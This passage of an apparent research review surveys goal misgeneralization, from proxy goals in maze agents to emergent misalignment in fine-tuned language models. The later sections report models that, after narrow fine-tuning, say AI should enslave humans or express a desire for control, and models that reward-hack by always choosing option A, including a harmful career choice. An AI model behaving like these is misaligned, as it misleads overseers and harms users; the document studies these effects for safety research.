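The pictures evidently contained enough information to identify the coin as a possible goal, and a single human choice was enough to select it. The ordinary agent therefore failed at least partly because it settled on a different explanation of the reward.

But ACE could not tell the candidates apart from the original training data alone; it also needed pictures from the new levels. Even then, it missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm, which belongs to Aligned AI, the company where two of the researchers worked. The researchers tested it in only one game.

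### Feedback from a language model

A language model can notice the proxy in place of a person. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a mouse in a maze with the cheese placed within a region at the corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they showed GPT-4 a sample of the mouse's routes and asked how the training might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location.

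The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and asked GPT-4 which route it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much GPT-4 would favour a move. For the last third of its training, the mouse returned to the original mazes and learned from this reward model.

The mouse earned more reward in the test mazes for seven of the ten region sizes. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, because the cheese was always in the corner and any reward for reaching it also rewarded going to the corner.

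GPT-4 could supervise the mouse without being good at mazes. It correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, but solved only 10% of the mazes itself. Its preferences depended slightly on which route was presented first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. More seriously, they describe training only two agents in each setting, one with the feedback and one without. Given the results with random seeds, some of the seven improvements could be luck.

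Nait El Barj and Sautory suggest that the mouse learned a location because locations are simpler to learn, because the cheese did not stand out, or because the input represents position more clearly. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, since they never changed how clearly the mouse could see the cheese.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Since failures in rare levels barely lower an agent's average reward, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to minimise their regret in the levels where it was greatest. The regret of policy π in level θ is

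G(π, θ) = (best possible reward in θ) − (reward π earns in θ).

A robot that always seeks the lamp has almost no regret when the lamp is above the dock, but a lot when they are apart. An adversary, a program that picks training levels with high regret, will keep sending the robot to rooms where the lamp and dock are apart until the robot learns to seek the dock. The researchers proved that if an agent's worst regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward will be within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels available to the adversary.

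In practice, the adversary keeps a collection of high-regret levels and replays them. A more advanced version also edits these levels slightly to produce similar ones. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods led agents to the cheese when 1% of the original levels separated it from the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best method worked in all three mazes at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

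That method used a program that calculated the best possible reward in each level. Usually a designer has to estimate this from the highest reward the agent has earned there so far. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much reward they were missing. With these estimates, the more advanced adversary produced worse agents than ordinary training did.

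The adversary must also be able to find or create levels that separate the goals, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The method failed when no original level separated the goals and the edits could not create one that did. When the edits could move the cheese freely, the method succeeded even without any such levels at the start.

The success of these methods shows that agents keep a proxy partly because correcting levels are rare. A further experiment by the same team shows that the proxy's availability is another reason. The agents in these mazes received grids of 0s and 1s marking where each kind of object was. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. In a linear network, six copies of an input would together gain strength six times as fast as one.

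The researchers varied the number of dish grids and kept the reward and the mazes the same. With one grid per object, even ordinary training was fairly robust when few levels put the cheese and the dish in different places. Adding dish grids made agents trained this way much more likely to pursue the dish. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation between extractability and what GPT-2 learned from rewards, because here the researchers changed how easy the proxy was to extract, and the agents' goal changed as a result. The regret-based methods performed about equally well with any number of grids, because the adversary kept choosing mazes in which an agent that went to the dish missed the cheese.

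## How earlier training changes which goals come easily

The agents that learned to seek the coin, the cheese and the keys all started from random weights. Large models go through several stages of training, and what a model learns in one stage can make a goal easier or harder to acquire in the next. Suppose the cleaning robot was first rewarded for finding lamps in a warehouse. If it then trains in rooms where the dock stands under a lamp, it can succeed immediately by finding the lamp, and it may never learn to recognise the dock. Brown and Young studied this kind of effect by training agents to reach one object, then another, and testing which objects they sought afterwards.

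### Two targets in succession

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The target is a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible targets. The researchers trained one agent on each target for 3 million steps, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained them for another 3 million steps, one on each of the eight red and black targets. They left out blue in this stage because they expected it to give the same results as red. Their main analysis covers these 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in all. They also trained 190 agents with distractors, objects that did not affect the reward, for a total of 298.

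For the two-object tests, the researchers added one colour (green) and two shapes (circles and hollow diamonds) to those of the targets, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs.

They scored the objects with the Elo system used to rate chess players, which assumes that the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. An agent that usually picks a red cross over a blue ring, and a blue ring over a black diamond, should therefore usually pick the red cross over the black diamond. The agents mostly fitted this pattern. Excluding near ties, the scores were 89.73% accurate on pairs left out of the fitting.

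The researchers then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Shape usually counted for more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Overall, the cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest.

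### Old values persist and new ones fail to form

One agent learned to reach a blue diamond, then a red cross. It came to seek crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature appeared in the second stage. The researchers found the same persistence across the two-stage agents by comparing agents whose training differed only in the feature being tested. This is a milder test than extinction because these agents never encountered a blue diamond that brought no reward.

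The results changed when the two targets shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than did an agent trained only on the red cross. Its preference for red already led it to the new target, so little error remained to drive learning about the shape, as in blocking and gradient starvation.

A developer could easily miss this. The agents' reward often dropped when the target changed, then recovered quickly. Sometimes it did not drop at all, because the new target had a feature that the agent already sought. Judged by its reward, such an agent would appear to have learned the new goal immediately.

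The order of the targets mattered too, but only if they shared a feature. In those cases, the cross often ended up with a much lower value when it belonged to the second target than when it belonged to the first.

### Training as projection

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences from the sequence of targets. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with ten latent variables, numbers that summarise the agent's preferences, one for each colour and shape. The value of an object is

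v = φ · Sw.

Here, w is the list of latent variables, and φ is a list of ten 0s and 1s that marks the object's colour and shape. The saliency matrix, S, is a table of numbers that converts the latent variables into a value for each feature. It determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

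If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Each stage of training changes w in small steps that increase

J = p + τh(p),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is 0.5. Without the entropy term, v would keep growing. With it, the slope of J with respect to v is (1 − τv)p(1 − p), which reaches zero when v = 1/τ. Training therefore stops once the target is worth 1/τ.

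Suppose S is the identity matrix, so each latent variable is just the value of one feature. Let every value start at zero, and let τ be 0.25, so training stops when the target is worth 4. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If the next target is a red ring, it is already worth 2 because it is red. Training then raises red and ring by 1 each, and cross stays at 2.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
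|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Red ring alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first row shows the same effects as the experiments. Cross keeps its value, red becomes stronger, and ring gets half the value it would have without the earlier training. Reversing the order swaps the values of cross and ring. Given a blue cross and a blue ring, an agent would prefer the shape from its first stage, even though it trained on the other shape more recently. After the sequence in the first row, it would even prefer a red cross, worth 5, to the red ring it had just learned to reach, worth 4. If the first target had been a blue cross, the two targets would have shared no features, and all four features would be worth 2 in either order.

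One can draw the second stage on a graph with the value of red on one axis and the value of ring on the other. The combinations that add up to 4 form a straight line, and training moves the agent from (2, 0) to the nearest point on that line, (3, 1). With ten variables, the line becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in more dimensions. Mathematicians call a move to the nearest point on it a projection. If the target is worth v₀ when a stage begins, the stage changes w by

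Δw = (1/τ − v₀)Sᵀφ ÷ ‖Sᵀφ‖²,

where ‖Sᵀφ‖ is the length of Sᵀφ, measured as the distance from zero. Because training takes the shortest route to the hyperplane, it leaves alone any earlier values that do not affect the new target.

Fitting the model to all 298 agents gave τ = 0.698. A target therefore ends up with a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it 81% of the time. The fitted matrix also gives each feature an effective learning rate: 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. If values start at zero, the cross gets about two thirds of the value of a red cross, but the diamond gets less than half the value of a red diamond. This matches the agents' choices, although the researchers used those same choices to fit the matrix.

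### Predicting the effects of new kinds of training

A better test is whether the model can predict the results of training unlike the training used to fit it. Brown and Young fitted it to one-stage agents and predicted the choices of two-stage agents. They then fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors. They measured the error with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which here shows how far the predicted probabilities of an agent reaching the first object, the second or neither are from the actual ones. It is zero if the predictions are exact.

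| Model | Error on two-stage agents | Error on agents with distractors | Error when fitted to all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
| Same model, ignoring order | 0.202 | 0.158 | 0.153 |
| Same model, last target only | 0.264 | 0.190 | 0.204 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.378 | 0.366 | 0.368 |

In both tests, the model's error was at most half that of the equal-chance baseline. The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. Fitting a separate value to every feature for every agent would still have left an error of 0.125 on the full data, so the model comes fairly close to the best that adding up feature values can achieve.

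The model that used only the last target did much worse, which confirms that earlier training matters. But ignoring the order of the targets made little difference. One reason is that order can matter only when the two targets differ but share a feature, which is true of 40 of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis. Even then, much of the result does not depend on order. In the worked example, training on the red cross and the red ring together would give red 2.67 and each shape 1.33. A model that ignored order would correctly predict that red matters most and would go wrong mainly in choices between crosses and rings. The researchers also suspect that their equations do not fully capture the effects of order. Including order gave a larger advantage, about 8%, when the researchers predicted two-stage agents from one-stage agents alone.

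The experiments used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. The researchers trained each agent with a single random seed and argue that the many similar combinations of targets partly make up for this. But the 96 two-stage agents started as copies of only 12 first-stage agents, so an oddity in one first-stage agent could have affected all eight of its copies. In the experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, the seed changed some agents' preferences, so repeating the 12 first stages with new seeds would be a valuable check.

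### Why these agents favoured shape

Langosco's maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seemed to rely more on colour than on shape. Brown and Young found the opposite and attribute their result to convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. But Langosco's agents also used a convolutional network and the PPO training algorithm, so the network design and algorithm cannot explain the difference by themselves.

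The earlier research that Brown and Young cite does not settle the question, because training could have produced the preference for shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found it in networks that had already learned to classify photographs. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), small networks developed it as they learned the names of objects, much as toddlers do. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) points out that the standard photographs have many more categories based on shape than on colour. Its own agents came to favour colour when they earned rewards for finding objects that matched eight shape words and eight colour words.

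In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested networks on pictures with reversed brightness, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. Networks that did equally well on the original pictures could differ greatly on the reversed ones. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks have no built-in preference for shape.

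The difference between the mazes more likely comes from how each one displayed its objects. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, agents that relied on the green channel seemed to prefer colour because they could not see a red line against black. Brown and Young's mazes contained black objects, so their floor must have been lighter. On a white floor, a red cross and a blue cross would both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that relied on this channel would therefore seem to prefer colour in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze and shape in Brown and Young's. Neither team tested this directly.

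Shape was also easier to see in the newer mazes, where each object had a 16-by-16-pixel square, than in Langosco's shrunken pictures. But visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because most agents still chose the gem over the red line in the simplified maze.

These results are compatible with the finding that image classifiers favour texture over shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) suggests that earlier networks seemed to favour shape because researchers had compared shape only with colour.

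### When networks become harder to teach

Earlier training often makes later learning easier. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), agents learned to find the objects named by words such as "fork" and "zebra". Agents that started from scratch spent much of their early training learning to see and move. An agent that had already learned 20 other words could skip most of this.

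Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a linear network, and sometimes worse. A simulated walking robot trained with PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then declined, although its task never changed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, and most of the units in its network had become inactive. The researchers largely prevented this by continually resetting a few little-used units and slightly penalising large weights.

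Training too heavily on early experience can impair an agent's later learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, updated a simulated robot's network 100,000 times on its first 100 observations. The robot did not recover even after almost a million more observations. In another experiment, an agent performed poorly because the researchers had updated its network too often. A new network learned quickly from the data that agent had collected, which showed that the data were adequate but the old network could no longer learn from them. Regularly resetting a network's last layers while keeping the data helped on many tasks.

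Brown and Young note that their results are consistent with loss of plasticity, but competition between features better explains the weak value of the cross. A general loss of plasticity should make every new feature harder to learn. In their experiments, agents learned a weaker value for the new shape when they already knew the target's colour than when they had trained just as long on a target that shared nothing with the new one. Their model also produces this effect without any loss of plasticity.

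Researchers still disagree about why plasticity declines. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they once blamed overfitting to early data but have since moved towards causes they can measure, such as inactive units and growing weights. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the causes remain unclear. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Random noise could accelerate the loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones.

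Some features are harder than others to learn after poor early training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, blurred the pictures at the beginning of an image classifier's training. If they removed the blur after more than about 40 to 60 passes through the data, the network made up to three times as many errors, even after 160 further passes with sharp pictures. Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels at the beginning did no lasting harm. An agent might similarly acquire a new goal more easily if the goal depends on features it already detects than if it must learn features its early training didn't require, though the experiment involved only classification.

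*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) showed that competition alone can produce such a critical period. The networks had two parallel pathways from input to output. Blocking one for the first 15 passes through the data let the other permanently take over more of the task, but blocking it for 15 passes after the 100th made almost no difference. The effect was stronger in networks with more layers, where small early advantages grow faster.

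### How reward training preserves earlier behaviour

Brown and Young's projection has a close parallel in the training of language models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proved that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 leads to the successful policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence. The model learns from answers it produces itself, so training mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers from another source, which can move it much further from its starting policy.

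The researchers tested this by training a language model with 3 billion weights to do mathematics, answer science questions or use software tools. Reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning that taught the new skill equally well. Learning only from its own correct answers worked about as well as learning from both its correct and incorrect answers, so the benefit came from using its own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion and found that supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting if the model generated new training answers at each pass through the data. Both papers measured abilities rather than goals, but the same reasoning suggests that an earlier goal could survive later reward training that does not conflict with it.

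Research on language models' opinions has found a similar pattern. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions, often very early in that stage. Later training on people's preferences between pairs of answers changed them little, probably because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually took similar positions.

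The researchers then created pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. PPO still had almost no effect, because the version they used penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Another method, direct preference optimisation, greatly strengthened positions the model already favoured but moved it only part of the way towards opposing ones.

Google's Gemini models show a similar pattern on safety tests. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two sets of versions had very similar results, so later training had changed little of what the tests measured.

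## How pretraining shapes what language models learn from fine-tuning

The agents in Brown and Young's mazes had learned to reach only one target before their second stage of training, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous collection of writing before fine-tuning. Representing what kind of person is writing helps the model predict text, because a doctor's next sentence will differ from a fictional villain's. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can then lower the loss by strengthening traits and concepts that the model already represents. If such a trait is linked to other behaviour, the model may learn much more than its fine-tuning data contains.

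### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example of this in 2025, and Nature published it in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When giving philosophical thoughts, for instance, it sometimes wrote that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley's team used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

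*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that the team also used to fine-tune models. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code as the main dataset, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone could not have caused the broad misalignment.

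*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The paper also reports the effect in models with only half a billion weights, and in models fine-tuned with a rank-1 adapter, a small addition to a model's weights that can change a layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Such a small change could hardly teach a model a new set of harmful behaviours, so most of what the model needed was probably there before fine-tuning.

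Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports it in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) reports some misalignment even after fine-tuning on harmless answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

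Most of these studies use Betley's test or a variation on it. The model answers open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, dozens of times each. Another language model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, points out that misaligned answers on this test may not reflect a general change in character. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may give more of it when asked for its one wish. The model would then only be applying the narrow lesson from its fine-tuning to a question open enough to allow it.

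### A shift towards a familiar character

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as a shift towards a persona, a character with consistent traits that the model learned about in pretraining. To look for such a persona, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers.

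From 2.1 million features, the researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity while it answers. Of the ten features with the strongest control over misalignment, the strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

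These features suggest how gradient descent could produce the effect. Strengthening a malicious or sarcastic persona makes incorrect answers more probable, which lowers the loss on a dataset of incorrect answers. But strengthening the persona also makes other behaviour connected with it more probable, such as recommending crimes.

Wang's team got similar results with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, by rewarding incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written answer to imitate, yet the models became broadly misaligned. Their written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". The researchers concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

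Researchers have also found personas without a sparse autoencoder. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues compared a model's activity when told to be evil with its activity when told to be kind. The difference is called a persona vector. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models' activity along such vectors, but Li's team doubts that this explains emergent misalignment.

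Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering experiments on four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made between 17% and 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Without fine-tuning on bad advice, one of the models, Gemma 3, gave misaligned answers 62% of the time when the researchers steered a single feature. In the other three models, steering randomly chosen features that had become more active during fine-tuning almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, so the effect depends on which feature is strengthened.

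OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features also became less active during the fine-tuning that misaligned the models, and that restoring those features could re-align them. Many of these features had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when suppressed, so their reduced activity is probably not the whole cause of the misalignment.

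To find out where the harmful features came from, Vetter's team ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated those features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and cynical opinion pieces. But fine-tuning on these documents barely misaligned the models and often made them incoherent. After fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents, up to about 10% of the models' answers were misaligned, with little incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect. One interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of assistant, and that examples of an assistant's answers do this more efficiently than stories.

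Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. Another experiment suggests that machine-written phrasing is not essential. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and even the highest-rated ones caused some. The effect of the highest-rated answers is hard to attribute to an evil character. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the models' earlier safety training.

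### Spread to similar prompts

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that one can predict where it will appear from the model as it was before fine-tuning. They record the model's internal activity h(x) at the end of a prompt x. They then average the activity over all the prompts in the fine-tuning data to get a central point, μ, and calculate

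d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where the cosine is 1 if h(x) and μ point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A prompt with a small d(x) is one that the model represents much like the training prompts.

The researchers took 822 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, keeping only those that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They fine-tuned several models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and had another model score each answer for harmfulness. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. The correlation was only −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts had not always drawn more harmful answers.

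The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best-performing layer of each network. For the three datasets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, the nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to say something harmful. Zhang and colleagues predicted the scores of individual questions from the models' activity before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

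Li's team also changed the format of training data while keeping its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as program functions that returned the same advice. Across the models and datasets they tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Ordinary questions resemble requests for advice more than unfinished programs, so the distance account predicts that rewriting advice as code will weaken its effect on the model's answers to those questions. But misalignment also dropped when the researchers rewrote insecure code as advice, according to a caption in their paper, whereas distance alone would predict a rise.

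### Testing each account against the other's evidence

Li and colleagues tested the persona account by comparing fine-tuned models with models they had only instructed to be evil. On an unfiltered set of prompts, harmfulness fell with distance in the models fine-tuned on insecure code, with an average correlation of −0.75. In the instructed models, the correlation averaged −0.08 and ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona.

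This rules out a complete switch of character, but not a persona that some prompts activate more than others. An instruction to be evil accompanies every prompt, so there is little reason to expect its effect to depend on how similar the prompt is to coding data. Fine-tuning supplies no such instruction, so the prompt itself has to bring out the persona.

A stronger objection is that misaligned models may not all change in the same way. Earlier work had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shift along nearly the same internal direction. Li's team confirmed this for medical and financial advice, where the directions had a cosine of 0.77, but found that the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing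 the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%.

So there is no single misalignment direction that one can remove from every model. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues finding the toxic feature in all their misaligned models, including those trained on code. A direction calculated from average activity can include differences in format as well as character, so two models could share one feature and still differ in their overall direction. The behavior of Wang's models also varied with their training data. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

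The distance account does not easily explain Betley's educational control. The control's answers were the same insecure code, and its prompts were also requests for code, so one might expect misalignment to spread to much the same questions. In the original tests it did not spread. The persona account can explain this result, because someone who supplies flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is not malicious. The extra wording in the requests could have changed their distance from the test questions, but nobody has shown that it changed enough to explain the result.

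The distance account also has difficulty explaining the effects of small changes to a prompt. Li's team added random tokens to the end of Betley's questions without changing their meaning. The harmfulness of answers to the same question then varied by an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model, but these changes had almost no correlation with distance. The team got correlations between 0.53 and 0.75 by fitting a new direction to the fine-tuned models' scores on other prompts. This method required scores from a model that was already misaligned, so it could not have predicted the misalignment before fine-tuning.

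Distance can help predict which prompts will bring out harmful behaviour, but it does not explain why training on insecure code leads to praise for enslaving humans instead of careless answers. Personas better explain the content of the answers, and the evidence for them is more direct, because the steering experiments changed the persona features themselves, whereas most of the evidence about distance is correlational. A third proposal, summarised in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), could connect the two. Under this proposal, networks store many features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. Training on data whose features lie close to toxic ones should then cause more misalignment.

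### Why the broad lesson may be easier

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and otherwise behave as before. It would have to recognize when the subject is finance and give bad advice only then, whereas a model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to recognize the subject. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the broad solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability.

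The training data may also give the model no reason to limit what it learns to one domain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on his work with Betley, Evans suggests that fine-tuning rewards malicious behaviour in one domain without any pressure to stay aligned elsewhere. A robot that has never seen the lamp away from the dock is in a similar position.

Zhang's team tried to find the narrow solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the advice at least as well as the other, judged by training loss, but remained better aligned on other questions. Such pairs should have appeared if the schedules had led to different solutions, but the team found no strong examples, and the largest differences shrank as they tested more questions.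 In most of their other experiments, too, misalignment rose as training loss fell.

The search covered only one model, trained on the same examples in every run. It suggests that a developer cannot easily avoid the broad solution by adjusting the learning rate, but other methods might still produce a narrow one.

### When the right answer is always A

Reinforcement learning can also teach a broad rule when every rewarded answer is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained language models on 1,266 of these questions, rewarding a correct choice and the right format. For some models the correct option was always A. Other models saw the same questions with the correct option in a random position.

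The table shows the results for one of the most affected models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. The last two rows come from a question about careers that offered a choice between honest work and killing people for money.

| Test | Trained with random positions | Trained with the answer always at A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on new maths questions | 67% | 26% |
| Chose A in maths | 33% | 99% |
| Chose A in other subjects | 27% | 77% |
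| Chose killing when it was option A | 4% | 84% |
| Chose killing when it was option B | 0% | 0% |

This model chose the harmful career only when that option was in position A, so it had learned a rule about position, not a preference for harm. Without the last row, it might look like a case of emergent misalignment. The test used only one question, but checking whether the choice depends on the option's position would be useful wherever a fine-tuned model makes a harmful choice.

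The models could still do maths. In one example, a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but it chose option A, which was 3, instead of option D, which was 2. According to a language model that judged the written reasoning, this model reached the right answer but chose a wrong option on 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, based only on the last number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%. The reward depended only on the letter chosen, so training did not require the choice to follow from the reasoning.

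The order of training may have made it easier for the models to learn the shortcut of always choosing A. In the first stage, they had to answer with just a letter. Most would have found it hard to solve a maths problem without writing out the steps, but they could choose A without solving anything. When the researchers later asked for reasoning before the answer, a model that had already learned to choose A would have earned full reward without using its reasoning. The researchers did not test how much the order mattered by training models with written reasoning from the start.

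Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not adopt the shortcut. They could already solve more of the problems before training, so the shortcut could help them less. But size and initial skill did not prevent it in every model. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 82% to 31%, and the model chose A 94% of the time.

### Recovery and the length of answers

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the correct option in random positions. Some recovered, but others kept part of the rule, which good results on maths would not have revealed. Two of the three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion weights still chose A about 84% of the time in other subjects. Models of this size also still chose the harmful career 70% of the time when it was option A.

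Emergent misalignment had seemed much easier to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that was misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its misaligned answers. When they instead used 120 good answers about health, 0.5% of the model's answers were still misaligned. If misalignment consists mainly of a few strengthened features, a little training could plausibly weaken them again.

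*An Emergent Mirage* found that response length explained most of a model's apparent recovery from fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, had seemed to recover with only 40 safe examples and then to resist a second round of risky advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. The researchers also failed to reproduce a sudden change in the adapter's weights that *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* had linked to the start of misalignment.

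The study used one model and mainly one dataset, so it does not show that length explains the recovery of Wang's models. But it does mean that researchers comparing harmful and harmless data should match answer lengths before attributing the result to the answers' content.

### Changing the prompt during training

Changing the prompts can also change what a model learns, even if the answers it trains on stay the same. Tan and colleagues do this with a method they call inoculation prompting. Each training prompt includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and they leave the instruction out when they use the model.

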